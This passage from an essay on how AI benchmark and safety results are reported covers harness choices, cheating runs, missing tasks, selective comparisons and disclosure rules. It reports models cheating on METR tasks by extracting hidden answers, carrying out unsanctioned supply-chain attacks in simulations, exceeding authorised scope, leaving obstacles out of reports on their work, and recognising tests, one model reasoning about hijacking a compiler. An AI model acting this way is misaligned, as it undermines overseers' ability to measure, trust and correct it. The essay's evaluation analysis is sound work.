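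This objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter, because keeping reasoning and summarising conversations requires no knowledge of any particular game. A bigger problem is that other developers' models don't get OpenAI's features. Claude Opus 5 has an official score of 30.16%, but Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims to have reached 99.95% with the same model. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, so it deserves some scepticism. But if it is even roughly right, the gap between Astra's 99.9% and Opus 5's 30.16% is mostly due to the difference in harnesses.

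A standard setting can also be unfair, even though every model faces the same conditions. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning. ARC Prize answers that a truly general intelligence should cope. That is reasonable for a benchmark meant to measure progress towards such a system, but it won't matter much to a customer who wants to know how well the model works in Codex.

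Customers need the score from the typical setting. OpenAI's argument is really for reporting that score, although Astra's typical setting also happens to produce its best score. But customers use different products and effort levels, so "typical" can be hard to define. Averaging over settings doesn't solve the problem, because the median of Astra's 12 scores is 79.7%, 17 points away from the nearest score it actually got.

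The best setting matters most when an evaluator wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous. A poor harness could hide a capability that someone with a better harness would find. Epoch AI's staff similarly think a standard harness is usually enough for comparing models, but that assessing the limits of what models can do requires leading products such as Claude Code.

However, the best score among many settings is partly luck, like the worst score among many subsets. A tester who tried several prompts on GPQA Diamond and published the 80% would probably get a lower score on a second attempt. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize runs each setting once and doesn't average, so the scores are weak evidence that Astra plays better at high effort (99.9%) than at max (98.6%). Developers can also keep adjusting a harness until it suits the test, or allow more attempts per item. Testing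 the chosen setting on fresh items and publishing that score removes much of the luck, as it does for a weak subset.

For most launches, I would expect two labelled numbers to serve readers better than either one alone, and there is room for both. -->

Buntz (2026) put both results in a news headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. ARC Prize now also publishes both scores and labels the harness used for each, so readers can use the Standard score to compare Astra with other models and the Provider Adapter score to see what it can do with OpenAI's features.

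### Safeguards on and off

Safeguards are part of the setting too. When AISI measures hacking ability, it may switch off the developer's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous behaviour) and give the model live internet access. AISI says it wants to know what models can do under the conditions a capable attacker could create, and that the public doesn't get models in this form.

Both settings matter. Suppose one model complies with 60% of harmful requests, but a filter blocks 95% of those answers, so users get harmful answers to 3% of harmful requests. Another model has no filter and complies with 3% of harmful requests. The two look equally safe with safeguards on, but anyone who bypasses the filter will get harmful answers from the first model 20 times as often as from the second.

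In September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on.) How far this finding applies to ordinary users depends on which of OpenAI's safeguards were on in the simulations.

OpenAI's launch announcement reports a result in the opposite direction. OpenAI tested whether each model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra never did. The tests use different tasks, so both results may be correct. But OpenAI specifies the safeguard setting only for Sol. If Astra was tested with safeguards on, they could account for some of the fall from 48% to 0%.

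### Runs in which the model cheated

Even with a fixed setting, the score can depend on which runs count. METR's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

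METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How cheating runs count | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none published |

A few runs on long tasks can have this much influence because the estimate depends on where the success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of four-hour tasks. In ten runs on 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly four times, fails four times and cheats twice. Its success rate on the 16-hour tasks is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards the cheating runs, and 60% if cheating counts as success. A straight line through the two success rates, with task length on a logarithmic scale, crosses 50% at about 10, 16 and 64 hours respectively. The 64-hour estimate is four times the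 length of the longest task in the example.

METR's 270-hour estimate has the same weakness. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the tasks take people from a few minutes to an entire day, so the estimate is far longer than any of them.

All three rules have drawbacks. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

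METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. That decision seems right. Transformer notes that the 11.3-hour figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, but Sol's position would partly reflect how often it cheated. A leaderboard that includes this figure should show the cheating rate beside it. Other testers face the same choice, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

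A model's time horizon also depends on which human runs are counted. METR bases each task's length on how long it took the people who completed it. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that accounting for failed human attempts would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend looks much more reliable than any single model's horizon.

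### Missing tasks and cut-off answers

Runs can also be missing for reasons that have little to do with the model. According to Epoch AI's staff, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because of infrastructure issues. Suppose a model solved 334 of the 477, or 70%. Its score on all 500 could be from 66.8%, if it failed the other 23, to 71.4%, if it solved them all. That range is narrow enough for many purposes, but the missing problems could still change which of two models with close scores ranks higher.

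Readers can work out such a range only if they know about the missing tasks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call reporting a partial test as if it were the full one "silent subsetting". They think the usual reason is cost, since the original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks and running an agent on all of them can cost thousands of dollars per model. In their audit, one auditor checked only 12 papers, so it can't establish how common the practice is. Using fewer tasks is sensible if the tester picks them at random and reports how many were used. Picking tasks that are cheap to run would probably make the test easier.

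A spending limit can have a similar effect. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but all 12 of Astra's published results cost more. If ARC Prize had enforced the cap, Astra would have had no score.

Some runs stay in the total but get a zero for the wrong reason. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, gave 150 mathematics questions to three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. Their results include enough detail to separate the zeros:

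| | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 450 | 300 |
| Marked correct | 373 (82.9%) | 225 (75.0%) |
| Cut off before a final answer | 49 | 5 |
| Other zeros | 28 | 70 |

Almost two-thirds of Qwen's zeros were answers cut off at the token limit. Leaving them out would raise Qwen's score to 93%, but this would probably overstate its accuracy, because questions that need long answers tend to be harder. Raising the limit is better. When Yang and Hou gave the DeepSeek models 8,192 tokens, none of their answers were cut off. Of the five that had been cut off before, three were now correct and two were wrong.

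The automatic marking was also a problem. After three language models rechecked some of the answers it had rejected, Qwen's 7.9-point lead became a 6.9-point lead for DeepSeek. Yang and Hou warn that the recheck covered 70 of DeepSeek's 75 zeros but only 24 of Qwen's 77. However, all but four of the unchecked Qwen responses had no final answer to check. Those four could have added at most 0.9 points to Qwen's score, so the unequal checking explains little of the reversal unless cut-off responses deserve credit.

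### How unequal coverage reverses a comparison

Missing runs do the most damage when two models are missing different kinds of task. Suppose a coding test has 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and two new invented models, C and D, each attempt 100 of the 200:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All attempted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |
| D | 19 of 20 (95%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 47 of 100 (47%) |

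D does better on easy tasks and on hard tasks, yet C leads by 31 points overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It happens here because 80% of C's tasks were easy, compared with 20% of D's:

**C = 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%**

**D = 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 35% = 47%**

If both models attempt the same tasks, the share of easy ones is the same for both. Call it w. D's lead is then

**w × (95 − 90) + (1 − w) × (35 − 30) = 5 points**

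whatever the value of w. On all 200 tasks, at the same success rates, C would score 60% and D 65%. A model that does better on every kind of task can't fall behind when both models face the same mix.

Both models in the example attempted half of the test, so reporting only the percentage covered would not show that they attempted different tasks. For coverage to be equal, the models must have attempted the same tasks, not just the same number.

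A tester could accidentally produce this kind of reversal. Hard tasks take longer and cost more, so they are more likely to hit a time limit or a budget. If the tester drops runs that time out, a slow model loses more of its hard tasks than a fast one, and its average rises. Counting timeouts as failures avoids this, as long as every model has the same limit and the tester reports how many runs hit it.

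When the missing runs can't be repeated, a reader with separate scores for easy and hard tasks can still weight those scores the same way for both models, as in the calculation above. A reader with results for each task can compare the models only on tasks that both attempted. That comparison is fair, but if the hardest tasks are missing, both scores will be higher than they would be on the full test.

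## What developers publish and what they withhold

A reader needs the result of every task to compare two models only on the tasks that both attempted. For most safety tests, only the developer has those results. The developer also decides whether to publish a system card, how much detail to put in it, and which older model to include alongside the new one.

In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Google then published a six-page card, and one expert called its safety information "meager", according to Fortune. Google denied breaking its commitments. Eighteen months later, Gemini 4 Argon came with a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report.

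Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the main developers' cards on his blog, thezvi, welcomed the longer report but found it frustrating because it often gave scores he had no way to interpret. Because length is a poor measure of disclosure, it is more useful to take one safety claim from each developer and check how far a reader can trace it back to the evidence.

### Following one claim in each card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims in its summary that Astra is "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. One test behind this claim uses a fixed set of biology, violence and cybersecurity attacks. OpenAI gives the share of attacks that each model refused, with a 95% confidence interval, and states that the production safeguards were off. Readers can therefore trace the summary's claim to specific results and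 see how they were obtained.

An interval also shows roughly how many items a score is based on. For a refusal rate of 95%, plus or minus two points, the normal approximation would imply about 0.95 × 0.05 × (1.96 / 0.02)² = 456 independent prompts. An interval of plus or minus ten points would imply only about 18.

OpenAI's other robustness and safety scores count different things:

| Test | What the score counts | Where the items come from |
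|---|---|---|
| Production Benchmarks | Responses that stay within OpenAI's policies | Real conversations that existing models handled badly |
| Fixed jailbreaks | Attacks that the model refuses | Attacker models told to beat past GPT models |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Whether the model withstands all of n attacks | Attackers that adapt to the model's answers |
| Indirect prompt injection | Average success in resisting attacks, per query | An automated attacker |

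The multi-turn test addresses one complaint about averages by counting a single harmful answer in n attempts as a failure. The prompt-injection score, which is an average, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would still have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 98%.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, includes a test in which teams worked on difficult scientific tasks with the model's help and experts graded their reports. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. According to the summary, the model hasn't reached CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The results below the summary cover two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths.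 Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first and 14 of the 16 in the second said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The counts are useful here because "81% of participants" would sound much more certain than "13 of 16". Even if the 16 answers were independent, the Wilson interval would run from 57% to 93%, and people in the same team presumably had similar experiences. Participants were also guessing what they could have done without the model.

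The results don't include a pass mark. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2, but he wants to know how high a number would have crossed the threshold. His complaint is fair, because if a developer decides what counts as dangerous after seeing the results, publishing every count won't show whether the decision was strict.

According to Mowshowitz, Google claims in its summary that Argon resisted prompt injection "in most test scenarios" and did significantly better than Gemini 3.8 Flash on all tests. "Most" could mean 51% or 99%. Gray Swan's outside tracker is more informative here, and gave Argon the lowest rate of successful attacks, 2.3% within 15 attempts. Google's model card is even vaguer about red teaming, stating that the results "satisfied required launch thresholds" without giving the margin.

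The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate chapters for chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, each with a section on independent external testing.

These documents also change after publication. Nineteen days after launch, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the test. It also removed a chart comparing how often different models reason about their graders, saying it wanted to reduce confusion. OpenAI lists both changes in a log at the top of the card. Without the log, someone who had copied the old figures would have no reason to check them again.

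### Which older model to compare with

Mowshowitz's most serious charge against Google is that it compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, "to ensure Argon always wins the comparison". He thinks the clearest of several examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

A developer can more easily report a win when it can choose which of two older models to compare against. Suppose all three models are equally good and their scores differ only by luck. The new model beats a given older model half the time, but it beats at least one of them two-thirds of the time, because it fails only when it scores lowest of the three. With k older models to choose from, the chance of beating at least one is k / (k + 1).

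The comparison model does change. In Google's summary, as Mowshowitz describes it, Argon produces less forbidden content than 3.1 Pro and resists prompt injection better than 3.8 Flash. The reason could be innocent, since 3.1 Pro is the older Pro model and 3.8 Flash is much more recent (Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates their cards to February 2026 and September). The change is a reason for suspicion, but to prove the charge for a particular test, a critic would need to show that the omitted model did better than Argon. Google could settle this by publishing both older models' scores on every test.

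Anthropic changes its comparison models too. Its card for Opus 5.5 compares the model with Opus 5 on harmful requests, Mythos 5.1 on biological risk and Fable 5.1 on the strength of its safeguards against jailbreaks. This looks less selective because the summary also includes unfavorable results, such as Opus 5.5 refusing malicious requests in agentic tests at the lowest rate of any model Anthropic evaluated. OpenAI's newest card also includes unfavorable results. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it found regressions in jailbreak resistance, and that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

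A comparison can favour the new model even when the older one is an obvious baseline. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Suppose an old model and a new one each mishandle 1,000 of 10,000 requests, with 500 failures in common. They are equally safe, but on a test made from the old model's 1,000 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 50%.

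OpenAI warns that error rates on these benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. It also says that earlier models' lower scores on the fixed jailbreaks are "expected", because the attacks were designed to beat them. The comparison therefore shows that Astra resists attacks that worked on its predecessors, but it exaggerates how much safer Astra is in general. OpenAI partly addresses this by taking half of the attacks from an attacker that it didn't use to generate training data.

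OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. According to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news roundup, Fable's result leaves out nine tasks in which a backup model was used. The two models cost the same per token, so the difference in cost must come from how many tokens they used or how OpenAI ran them. OpenAI disclosed the missing tasks, so readers can at least ask how Astra did on them.

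### Testing in private and publishing the best

Developers can also choose which version of a new model to publish results for. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's Elo-style rating.

Singh and colleagues found that a few large developers could enter several private versions of a model, look at the ratings and publish only the best. They identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, compared with less than a third for 83 open models combined. Developers can use such data to train models that appeal to the leaderboard's voters. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere,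 whose own models compete on the leaderboard.)

Choosing the best of many ratings inflates the result even if the versions are identical. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of 27 will be about 20 points above the true value on average.

The leaderboard's operator, LMArena, replied that its policy on private testing was public and open to every developer. It also disputed several of the figures and the simulations. Its best argument was that a model keeps receiving votes after release, so a rating inflated by luck should fall.

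That argument accounts for luck, for the same reason that a retest on fresh items does, but not for a real advantage from the extra practice. A developer who tries 27 versions learns what voters like, perhaps longer or more cheerful answers, and similar people casting new votes will favor the same things. Whether that counts as distortion depends on whether the reader wants to know what Arena voters prefer or how capable a model is.

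New votes also don't help if the rated version isn't the one customers get. Meta advertised a high Arena rating for an experimental version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the open model people could download.

Private testing is a normal part of development, and a ban would be hard to enforce. It would be easier for developers to publish the number of versions they tested. A label such as "best of 27 versions" would alert readers to both problems, and the developer could also report the final version's rating from new votes alone.

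### Good reasons for keeping tests secret

The strongest reason to withhold part of a test is that someone could misuse it. Grading a test of whether a model will help make a weapon may require correct instructions for making one. Attackers could use a list of jailbreaks that worked. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), argues for maximum transparency by default but makes exceptions for both kinds of material.

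Its third exception is for test items that could end up in training data, as happened with ARC-AGI-1. Anthropic first stated in its card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model only on the benchmark's public training set, then corrected this to a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. The reported scores remained meaningful because they came from a semi-private set that the model hadn't trained on. If ARC Prize had published every puzzle, there would have been no semi-private set to test on.

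Keeping a small portion of the test secret may not be enough. ISED points out that developers can use published items to generate similar ones for training, so an evaluator would have to withhold a large proportion of the test to reduce this risk substantially.

Developers also have reason to keep tests secret because training on published tests could make them easier for models to recognise, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer. Mowshowitz reports that Argon is much more aware of evaluations than earlier Gemini models, and that OpenAI saw more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. After launch, OpenAI revised its discussion of GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests to stress that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

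But keeping test items secret offers limited protection. In one of Argon's tests, the model considered hijacking a compiler (a program that translates code), then reasoned that it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". It apparently recognised the kind of situation, and nothing suggests that it had seen that particular test before. Making tests more realistic would probably help more than hiding the items, and a developer can publish evidence that a model recognised a test without publishing the items.

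Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold information. Mowshowitz says Google is vague about its safeguards in order to protect trade secrets. That might justify leaving out how a filter works, but the filter's failure rate doesn't seem to be the same kind of trade secret.

### What a developer can publish instead

Most of these reasons apply much less to the totals than to the prompts and answers. Model A's developer could keep all 20 prompts in subset 4 secret and still publish "12 of 20 failed". Nobody can train a model on that count, and it contains no instructions for making a weapon.

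Publishing a subset's failure rate could help an attacker a little by revealing which kind of request to try, especially if the subset has a narrow label. A result listed as "Weapons: 12 of 20" reveals less than one that names a particular toxin. A determined attacker would probably find a 60% weakness within a few attempts anyway, so secrecy would mainly keep customers from learning about it. The developer has a better case for waiting to publish until it has a fix when a failure takes thousands of attempts to find.

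Any delay in publishing a result needs a deadline, since otherwise a developer could postpone bad news indefinitely. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the company 90 days before they publish. A developer could adopt a similar rule for subset scores and print "one result withheld until 1 March" in the meantime.

ISED suggests sharing different amounts with the public, with trusted bodies such as governments, and with the model's developer. If an outside tester had found A's weakness, it could divide the evidence like this:

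| Audience | What the tester could share about subset 4 |
|---|---|
| Public | 12 of 20 failed (39% to 78%), the number of separate scenarios, how experts wrote and checked them, and an invented example |
| Government institutes and approved auditors | The 20 prompts and A's answers, under agreed controls |
| A's developer | The prompts, the answers and any attack that worked |

An auditor with the prompts can check the number of scenarios, recompute the rate and confirm that the developer didn't drop a subset. The public then has to trust the auditor, so ISED also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer.

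Outside access can cast doubt on a developer's conclusion, as it did with Mythos 5.2. One of Anthropic's risk thresholds concerns whether AI is speeding up its own research, and Anthropic said in the Opus 5.5 card that its measures didn't show a sustained doubling of the pace. Mowshowitz reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic's models, estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, potentially up to three, and he argues that Anthropic can't confidently rule out crossing the threshold. The estimate was for a newer internal model, so it doesn't settle the question for Mythos 5.2, but without it readers would have had only Anthropic's own judgement.

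For leaked test items, an evaluator can publish part of a benchmark and keep the rest secret. Suppose a model scores 90% on 100 published items and 70% on 100 secret ones of the same kind. The difference is 20 points, and its standard error is

**√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 5.5 points**

A gap of nearly four standard errors is very unlikely to be luck, so the model has probably trained on the published items or on close imitations. The 70% score is the better estimate of what it can do. Both conclusions depend on the evaluator having assigned items to the two halves at random, because keeping the hardest items secret could produce the same gap without any such training.

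### What standards and laws ask for

Most of the guidance on reporting results is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the guide NIST AI 800-2 as an initial public draft, with comments due by the end of March. One of the guide's three groups of practices covers analysing and reporting results. NIST calls the practices preliminary and their adoption voluntary.

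ISED's principles are also advice. They ask evaluators to state the purpose of a test, its method, the version and settings of the model, and the limits of the results. On numbers they are quite firm, saying that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals". Their example is a score of 83 out of 100, which has an interval of 74% to 89%. Another model's 87 might therefore not be a real improvement. (If both models answered the same 100 questions, comparing them question by question would give a more precise answer than checking whether the intervals overlap.)

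STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is more specific. Developers who follow it give an example item, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, and state which results would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability. Stating these thresholds directly addresses Mowshowitz's complaint about CB-2, provided that the developer sets them before running the test.

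The safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to send a detailed model report to the EU's AI Office. The report must include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act legally requires developers to evaluate the most capable models.

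California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, whose final version largely follows SB 53, takes effect in January 2027. FORSMILE reports that the state's attorney general has already set up a unit to enforce it.

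| | Binding? | What it asks for on results | Who sees them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | No (draft) | Good practice in analysis and reporting | Readers of the evaluator's report |
| ISED's principles | No | Settings, limits and confidence intervals | The public, with more detail for trusted bodies |
| STREAM | No | Example item, number of runs, uncertainty and levels of concern | Readers of the model report |
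| EU Code of Practice | Only for developers that sign | Detailed results and at least five random examples per test | AI Office, with a summary for the public in some cases |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The public |

Model A's 60% on subset 4 could go unreported under most of these rules. If the subset concerned fraud, SB 53 probably wouldn't cover it, because the law defines catastrophic risk as only very large harms. If it concerned biological weapons, SB 53 requires a summary of the results without specifying subset scores. A's developer could also follow ISED's advice by reporting a 2.7% failure rate with an interval of 1.9% to 3.9%, since the principles don't explicitly include a breakdown by subset.

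The EU's random examples wouldn't reliably expose the problem either. Five examples from A's 1,000 answers would have about a 13% chance of including at least one of its 27 failures, and about a 6% chance of including one of the 12 from subset 4. If the developer instead submitted five examples from each subset, 15 more in total, the chance of including at least one of those 12 failures would be over 99%.
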